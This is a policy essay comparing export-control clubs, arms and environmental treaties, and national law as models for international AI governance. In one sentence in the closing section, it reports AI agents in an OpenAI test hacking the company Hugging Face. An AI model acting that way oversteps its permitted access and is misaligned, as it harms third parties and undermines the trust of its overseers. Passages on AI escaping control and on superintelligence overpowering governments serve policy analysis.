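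The new club was weak from the start. Its members maintain common lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell one another about certain sales, but each decides for itself what to export. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that members cannot veto one another's exports and that China, Israel and Belarus stayed outside. It also reports that Russia has sometimes obstructed changes to the lists and tended to treat information exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence.

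After 2022 the problem became much worse. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept several new items off the lists. According to WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, the other members can't remove Russia because expulsion would need unanimity, and Russia would not vote against itself. Russia has also blocked Montenegro from joining, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

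The Wassenaar Arrangement still does some work. Its account of its latest annual meeting records new guidance for companies, technical contacts with the missile and nuclear clubs, and a briefing for outsiders. But it exists to keep up with new technology, and it can't do that unless it can add new technology to its lists.

Smaller groups of members have adopted export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on certain emerging technologies, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls the members' separate controls an early step toward a new regime. The American exception is also a small club benefit, because countries that match the controls can buy the goods with less paperwork.

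The European Union moved more slowly. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 EU trade ministers backed work on a law to adopt controls that Russia had blocked. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits to its own control list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this as a way to sidestep Russia's veto.

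This workaround was possible because Wassenaar's members had always licensed exports under national law. A government could tighten its controls without anyone's permission, but it needed enough partners to stop buyers from going elsewhere. A few partners may be enough for chip-making equipment. When dozens of countries make the goods, a small group that restricted exports would mostly lose sales to the members that did not.

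### FATF and the banks

The G7 countries created FATF because money laundering was hard for any country to fight alone. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that the United States had outlawed money laundering and feared that its banks would lose business to banks in countries that had not. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, terrorist finance became the more urgent concern. The hijackers had received their money mainly through ordinary bank transfers, which no bank had flagged as suspicious.

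FATF's members agree on standards for laws and bank checks, and most other countries have promised to follow them through regional bodies. FATF then checks whether countries comply. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the procedure. A team of about five experts, volunteered by their governments, visits the country for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks of drafting and comment follow before all the members meet to settle the final report.

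A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them may go on the grey list. One that won't cooperate can go on the blacklist, and FATF then calls on other countries to take measures against it. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

Any penalty for being on FATF's grey list comes from private banks, because the listing itself forbids nothing. Banks have to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely. If they fail, their own regulators can fine them, and Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion. Many banks therefore feed FATF's list into the software that scores each customer's risk. A payment to a listed country may then be held until a person checks it, and some banks stop dealing with the country altogether. Morse argues that the country's own banks then lobby their government for stricter rules so that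 FATF will remove the country from the list.

If Morse is right, FATF gets around the usual free riding on enforcement, because banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves from fines, whether or not they care about the club's purpose.

### What grey-listing does to a country's money

A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries reveals little about the effect of a FATF listing, because FATF lists countries for having weak laws, which may deter investors anyway. Investors can also anticipate a listing and leave beforehand.

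Kida and Paetzold tried to deal with this statistically in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper. They started with 2,842 variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these, and used a method called lasso to select those that best predicted either capital flows or grey-listing. With the selected variables held constant, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%.

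This estimate is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The analysis covered 81 countries, only 28 of which had been on the list, and periods around a listing made up about 0.7% of the observations. The result also depends on the length of these periods. The fall is 4.8% with one quarter on either side of a listing and 8.2% with four, perhaps because a longer period includes other bad news.

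Lagarda and Verastegui applied similar methods to newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual output of $100 billion, that is roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under the earlier estimate. Because a country's underlying weaknesses rarely change overnight, they also looked for a sudden break in the quarter when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow came back.

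*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) presents findings that cast doubt on the idea that markets punish listed countries. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, estimated a fall of about 15% in lending by foreign banks, but missing data had reduced her sample to 656 observations. In a sample of 2,680, the fall shrinks to about 2% and is no longer statistically significant. Listing may have little effect because banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers.

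Taken together, the studies suggest it is more likely than not that at least some countries lose a moderate amount of inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui find the effect mainly in developing and emerging economies and in those most open to trade. They caution that their data miss money that moves through informal dealers or digital currencies, which may be harder to monitor than banks.

### New laws, old habits

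The evidence that FATF changed national laws is stronger. Morse reports that in 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF began publishing its present lists in February 2010, which is consistent with the lists having contributed to the increase. Governments were also copying one another and receiving advice, which could also explain the increase, but Morse's 2019 analysis concludes that listing itself significantly increased the number of states with such laws.

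In one of her cases, the Philippines, companies that handled money sent home by workers abroad pressed the government to change its laws. Bank lending to the country had hardly changed when FATF first put it on the grey list, but fell sharply when FATF threatened harsher measures. In another case, FATF had to threaten to suspend Turkey, which was already a member.

Governments may also act because they believe the list will hurt them, whether or not it does. That could explain why laws spread so quickly even though economists still disagree about the size of the financial damage. Relying on this belief lets a club get results with little effort, but it might stop working if governments no longer believed in the penalty.

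A country's laws against money laundering don't reliably show what its banks do. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states fully or largely comply with the requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet leaked records showed Swiss bankers at HSBC helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and researchers who posed as customers found that banks often failed to make the required checks, with wealthy countries among the worst. The studies of grey-listing also don't establish that it reduces crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say this explicitly about their own study.

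### Did the clubs need a treaty behind them?

Supporters of universal treaties can argue that the successful clubs relied partly on such a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *About the NSG* describes its guidelines as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. Members ask buyers to accept inspections, so they need an organization that employs inspectors. A treaty that most buyers have signed also makes a refusal to sell look less like rich countries protecting their industries.

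FATF is a good test of this argument because a treaty came first. Halonen explains that the Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999 gave its parties a legal basis for making the financing of terrorism a crime. In September 2001, the UN Security Council added Resolution 1373, which HSToday says aimed to make it a crime everywhere. Eight years later, only about 20 countries had strong laws against it, by Morse's count. The rapid change came after FATF started to publish its lists, which suggests that a universal rule was not enough.

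The convention still helped. FATF's standards refer countries to it for what their laws should prohibit, so FATF's members did not have to negotiate a definition themselves. *Financial Action Task Force and the Fight against Money Laundering* (2025) credits FATF with a high level of compliance outside the traditional channels of international law. That fairly describes the enforcement but understates the convention's contribution to the content of the standards.

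The missile club has no universal treaty behind it, but the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* finds that it has had demonstrable successes. Even its sceptics concede that it has helped in a few cases. A club can therefore work without a treaty, but it needs clear rules and some way to check compliance. The nuclear club gets much of both from a treaty, while FATF has its own reviewers.

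### Why some clubs did better than others

Having few suppliers helped the nuclear and missile clubs at first. This advantage faded as other countries learned to make the goods, and it never existed for most chemicals. Having few suppliers also does little to restrain the suppliers themselves.

FATF has more influence over laws than the Wassenaar Arrangement has over exports, partly because of peer review. FATF's members send people to inspect a country's laws and banks, grade what they find and publish the results. In Wassenaar, governments mostly report on themselves, and the missile club's late reports show how poorly self-reporting can work. But peer review would probably have achieved less without a penalty, since FATF had been reviewing countries since the 1990s and terrorist-financing laws spread quickly only after 2010.

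FATF's most unusual feature, its use of private banks, may be hard to copy. Banks avoid listed countries because a careless transaction could bring a large fine at home, and business with most small countries is not worth that risk. Companies that sell reactors or missile parts have the opposite incentive, because a country that other suppliers refuse will pay more. Governments would have to make the risk of punishment outweigh the profit, which requires regulators who can trace the goods and are willing to punish their own exporters.

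Deciding by consensus has harmed some clubs more than others. FATF also seeks consensus, yet it suspended Russia in February 2023, while Wassenaar's members could not add items to a list over Russia's objection. Most of the countries FATF wants to change have no part in its decisions, whereas Wassenaar admitted Russia, the successor to COCOM's main target, and gave it a veto. A supplier group can survive having rivals as members if they all want to keep the goods from third parties, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear technology even during the Cold War. It is much less likely to survive if its members want to keep the technology from one another.

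## What can treaties do that clubs cannot?

A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a state's factories and can hold rival states to the same rule, provided they agree to join. A club can refuse to sell to a state, but it has no right to inspect that state's factories, and its rules don't bind a government that never accepted them. Persuading rivals to join a treaty usually takes years, and the rule often gets weaker during negotiations.

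### The case for treaties

A treaty can put the same duty on strong and weak states. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party. Russia and the United States, which held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks, had to destroy theirs under inspection. Supplier groups, by contrast, often ask buyers to accept limits that some of the sellers don't accept themselves. A government can defend a limit at home more easily when its rivals have to follow the same one.

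A treaty also binds a state's later governments until the state formally withdraws. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have made only political promises, which a new government can drop without breaking international law. A weaker duty begins as soon as a state signs a treaty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on AI law, cites Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

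The greatest advantage of treaties is probably that they can give states the right to inspect sites on a rival's territory. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. An export ban could not have given either side this access. A treaty open to all states can achieve something similar through an international body. Iran, for example, admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to its enrichment plants for years, though it would hardly have let in American officials.

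People who may suffer from a technology also have a claim to a say in its rules, and their governments sometimes hold something that the rule-makers need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. A club of countries with the best laboratories could not have tracked the virus properly without those samples.

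Most countries have much less to withhold over AI, since the frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Their claim to consent is therefore mainly moral, because a system that escaped control could harm people who had no part in building it. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) makes this case by contrasting that summer's G7 meeting, where leaders and technology executives talked while the rest of the world watched, with a scientific panel set up by all 193 UN members.

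### Slow talks, weak terms and the right to leave

Getting every country's consent takes time. In November 2026, in the 14th year of talks on weapons that choose their own targets, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the underlying convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Seven countries had proposed negotiating actual rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result.

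States can agree on a treaty faster when reluctant states stay away. Canada and its partners moved talks on a ban on anti-personnel landmines out of a forum that required consensus, and finished the treaty in December 1997, after 14 months. But China, Russia and the United States never joined.

The landmine ban also shows how treaties can lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave. All five border Russia, and they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia kept. Most arms treaties let members withdraw because states would be reluctant to sign otherwise. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

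Because states can leave, treaties do not always outlast the governments that joined them. A departing state's public notice does give the other parties some warning, but three months is short if the state did most of its preparation while it was still a member.

### Breadth and depth

States keep most of their treaties. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may not be good news, because many treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. They called a treaty's strictness its depth. A deeper treaty gives its parties more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

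Depth tends to conflict with breadth, the number of states taking part. Suppose states A, B and C are negotiating how many times a year inspectors should visit each dangerous laboratory. Without an agreement, A would arrange five visits, B three and C one. If the others accepted the same number, A would agree to up to ten, B to up to six and C to only two.

| Agreement | A | B | C | Total | Lowest |
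|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| All three, at least two visits | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| A and B only, at least six visits | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| All three, with a lighter duty for C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

If all three must accept one rule, C sets it at two visits. A and B already have more than that, so the treaty adds only one visit, though all three governments can report full compliance. An agreement between A and B alone adds four. This smaller agreement is better if safety depends on the total number of visits, but it achieves nothing if safety depends on the least careful state, because C still has only one.

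The last row avoids the trade-off by giving C a lighter duty. This gives up the equality that makes treaties attractive, and A and B may refuse if they expect risky work to move to C. In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested another solution, in which the keenest states agree on a strict rule and admit others later, as they become willing to meet it. A club could grow into a treaty this way, but only if it is safe to leave C out until it is willing to join.

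### Three arms treaties

| Treaty | In force | Parties | How parties check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | About 190 | International inspectors, except for the five recognised nuclear powers | Few new nuclear states, but large arsenals remain |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | No inspections | A strong norm, and at least one huge violation |
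| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | International inspectors | All declared stocks destroyed |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198, including the EU | Reports by governments and measurements of the air | About 99% of the controlled gases phased out |

The NPT covers less than its nearly universal membership suggests. It lets five states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and those five own the great majority of the world's warheads. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty requires its other members to accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no nuclear material has gone missing. The inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and look for the loss of a "significant quantity", such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly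 what a first bomb might need.

For two decades this system mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, so states that want to hide something can refuse it.

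The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. Soon after signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and other parties to the treaty had no right to inspect the laboratory.

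From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol to fill this gap. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories, accepted occasional visits, and faced investigations when another party accused them of cheating. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. The Americans had a point about detection, since a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a small vial and destroy it before inspectors arrive. But Sverdlovsk suggests a right to investigate would have been worth having. The Soviet explanation survived for more than a decade largely because outsiders couldn't examine the evidence.

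Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because armies need them by the tonne and making them leaves traces. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of it. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. No party has ever used this right, perhaps because governments fear exposing their sources or being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

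A universal treaty that decides by majority vote can be harder to paralyse than a small club. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objection, to let the convention's staff identify who was responsible for such attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, where one member can block almost anything, could not have taken either step.

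### How the Montreal Protocol borrowed a club's incentive

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the four that every state has joined, and it became stricter as its membership grew. When governments adopted it in 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases. As the science became more alarming, they decided to phase out these gases.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty to stop companies from moving production there. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The ban later covered some products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. Like a club's exclusion penalty, it meant that a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers as others joined. Every state eventually joined, so the penalty no longer applied to anyone.

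Two details made the penalty work better. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases had ratified it, so the market closed to outsiders was large from the start. The parties could also exempt an outsider that met the treaty's limits without joining. This made the ban easier to defend, because it penalized countries for what they did with the gases rather than for refusing to sign.

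The parties combined this penalty with help for developing countries, which got ten more years to comply. From 1990, a fund also paid the extra cost of changing their factories. This matches the last row of the example, where C has a lighter duty, except that developing countries eventually had to meet the same duty as the other parties.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, but the gases it controls mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

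An AI treaty could copy the trade ban by forbidding parties to sell advanced chips to non-parties. But the ban would hurt non-parties only if the main sellers joined, especially the United States. AI training also leaves nothing in the air to measure. As with climate change, the substitutes for a dangerous system might cost its developers far more than new refrigerants cost the chemical industry.

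### The Pandemic Agreement in late 2026

Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021, during Covid-19. According to WHO, its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, but it does not bind anyone yet. They left the hardest subject, how countries share dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). States can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

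The annex is meant to settle the dispute that Indonesia started. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, drug makers in the system would give WHO rapid access during a pandemic to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). WHO would distribute these according to risk and need.

The dispute is about how to make companies share benefits in return for samples and data. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Some negotiators want such contracts written into the annex, while others want only minimum terms there, leaving WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. In July 2026, the African states and the European Union presented rival models. Both include a network of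 laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a user's duty to share benefits begins.

WHO's members missed their first deadline for the annex and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations thought the stakes were too high to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March 2027. Members aim to present the annex to the World Health Assembly that May (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

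Even if negotiators meet that date, they will have needed about five and a half years to produce a text states can sign, after a pandemic that killed millions of people. Both sides have reasonable concerns. Poor countries would hand over samples at once and receive vaccines only later, so they want an enforceable promise, while companies will avoid a system that costs them too much. A small club could have moved faster, but it would have lacked many of the countries where new viruses appear. The agreement also has no laboratory inspectors, so it would help more with responding to an engineered pathogen than with stopping someone from making one.

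### AI's first treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to make the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States but not China. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only the EU as having ratified it.

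The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect roughly three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Other states can join only with the unanimous approval of those that have already joined.

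Even if ratified, the convention would give parties considerable leeway. Article 3, reproduced by lagen.nu, applies its rules directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way of its choosing that fits the convention's purpose. The EU says it will use its existing AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The convention also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

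A company training a frontier model for its own use might therefore face no new duty. The convention's negotiators were mainly concerned with how governments use AI on their citizens, but the same gap would be a serious failure in a treaty about loss of control. Two years were not enough to get the convention five ratifications, even with terms this flexible, so a stronger treaty with inspections would probably take longer.

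### A panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN has started by gathering evidence rather than making rules. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, and governments discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva, and plans a fuller one for 2027. The panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

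Neither body can bind a state, but both could still matter. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, repeatedly tightened their limits on the advice of scientific panels whose findings they all accepted. For that to happen with AI, rival governments would have to trust the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy, and that such bodies lose authority when they don't. Agreeing that a danger exists may also not be enough if nobody can say where it begins, as in the experiments on danger points.

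### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Researchers have drafted much stronger treaties than any government has proposed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and combined parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would work in three steps:

- The parties set a threshold for the compute used to train a model. Developers could work below it without special oversight.
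- Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model itself, the developer's protection against theft, and the way the company makes decisions about safety.
- An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test AI, would oversee the audits. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, they could order the developer to pause.

The treaty is conditional, stopping development only if the audits reveal a reason to. A government that doubts the danger could sign it more easily than a ban, because it would expect the pause never to happen.

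Choosing the threshold is difficult. The proposals reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, so the lowest threshold would cover many models that nobody now considers dangerous, and the highest would cover far fewer. The right figure also changes as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth, a threshold of 10²⁵ must fall to 10²⁴ to cover models with the same ability. Proposed revision schedules range from once a year to every couple of months, while an ordinary treaty amendment can take years to ratify. A treaty could avoid this delay by following the Montreal Protocol, which lets a large enough majority of its parties tighten existing limits for everyone without a new ratification.

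The audits are a weaker part of the plan. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite the British institute's own statement that such tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails to help with a biological weapon in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers the questions correctly may still be of little use to an amateur. The treaty's effect therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The institutes will seldom be able to order a pause if they must first prove that a model is dangerous. Some of the proposals instead require developers to prove safety, which few could do today, so under that rule the conditional treaty would become close to a ban.

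The plan has a practical advantage because a network of the institutes already exists, but governments created them mostly to test and advise. Under the plan, the US government would have to let a body that includes foreigners halt an American company's most valuable project, and the Chinese government would have to accept the same for its own companies.

### A ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion for an unconditional international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. He believes nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a scientist who found a way couldn't stop another company or country from going ahead without it. On this view, a club or a national law would not be enough, because a single exception anywhere could be fatal.

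Miotti thinks states could enforce a ban on superintelligence because the chip supply is concentrated and large data centres are visible. Member countries would forbid building it at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence against anyone outside who tried to. Like the Montreal Protocol, his treaty would thus penalise outsiders as a club does. He wants governments to act soon because, within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could make the work too easy to hide.

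Miotti's most important claim is that no country has an interest in anyone building a machine that could overpower every government, including its own. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence will see an advantage in building one. The parties to a treaty would also have to define superintelligence in terms that inspectors could check before it existed, which would again mean setting thresholds for compute. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. He notes that no state has used one in war since 1945, but that record began 25 years before the NPT took effect, and fear of retaliation probably explains a good deal of it.

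The main objection to an AI treaty is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, won't sign. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, conclude that the politics and economics of AI make binding coordination close to impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let an agreement constrain them. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology and have little interest in strict rules.

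Events since then largely support them. In September 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the company Hugging Face, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), President Trump told the UN the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Rivalry alone doesn't rule out a treaty, however. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT together in the 1960s because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states. In 1972 they also limited their own missiles, and they checked compliance by satellite so that neither had to admit the other's inspectors. AI lacks a limit that each rival would accept in order to bind the other, and a way to check compliance without exposing their models.

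Wilkinson and colleagues expect that only a crisis will change this, and advise governments to prepare treaty texts in advance. Chernobyl is their most encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects. But neither convention lets anyone inspect a reactor, and the nuclear safety convention that followed in 1994 relies on states reviewing one another's reports. Within months of an AI disaster, governments could likewise accept a duty to report accidents, but still leave each country to decide which systems its companies may build.

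## How far can national regulation go alone?

Until governments agree on more, each country decides for itself what its AI companies may build and sell. Supporters of national regulation think governments should focus mainly on their own laws for now. Courts can enforce these laws, and regulators can demand documents and fine companies that don't comply. A legislature can change the law without asking any other country.

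National laws can also cover much of the danger, because a few countries host nearly all frontier developers. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government can watch a small number of firms fairly easily, and that smaller companies tend to copy the leaders.

Even clubs and treaties depend on domestic law. Supplier groups work through their members' export licences, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the activities it bans crimes under domestic law. Japan signed that convention in 1993 but did not outlaw sarin production until April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway.

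National law can also be slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. That is over five years, nearly as long as the Pandemic Agreement will have taken if negotiators finish its annex on time.

### The argument for starting at home

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that international institutions designed before a crisis will almost always fail. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he thinks the United States has little need for an agreement and that checking compliance would expose confidential models. Smaller powers have little to bargain with.

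Leicht's other reason is that governments disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds. Talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright may end up covering weapons, and by then presidents will have taken over from the technical officials who made the early compromises. He also agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues that agreements will come after a shock. In 1922, for example, naval powers agreed to limit their fleets once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. He therefore wants experts to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis.

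This is a good argument against spending years designing a world AI agency. It supports national rules less well, because Leicht's main example of a negotiation overtaken by events is the EU AI Act, which nearly failed when AI became politically important. Foreign governments can't veto domestic law, but politicians at home can still change their minds. Waiting for a shock also works only if governments are still able to respond after the first disaster.

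Ball goes further and says that American efforts are best spent on domestic rules, which other countries could adopt later. He sees no current path to global governance but thinks brief opportunities may arise, which the United States could use best if it already had working rules. He proposes that the government license private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

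This scheme's weakness is that a careless developer could stay out and lose only the legal protection. But Ball is right about timing, because a country that has never audited a frontier developer will struggle to explain to others how to do it.

The think tank IFP combines domestic rules with preparation for an international agreement. It wants Congress to require more openness about AI systems that do AI research, and to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. It also wants funding for ways to verify what happens inside data centres, so that the United States could later check whether China was keeping to a deal. Pursuing both seems better than choosing between national rules and an agreement, because verification takes years to develop and a crisis may leave only weeks to act.

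### Three ways to reach beyond the border

A government can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling to its citizens. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes two ways European rules can spread beyond Europe. Companies may apply them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect.

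The Brussels effect depends on a large market, a capable regulator and a product that is hard to split into regional versions. Suppose a company expects to earn €500 million from a model in Europe, and European law requires safety tests that cost €5 million. The company will run the tests, and customers everywhere will get a tested model. If the law instead requires a six-month delay, the company can release the model elsewhere on time and make only Europeans wait. Testing requirements therefore spread to other countries more easily than delays do. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could interpret images but withheld them from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

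Export controls reach abroad by restricting what leaves the country, but they work only if foreigners can't easily get the product from another seller. American chips meet this condition for now. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips installed abroad years ago, if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

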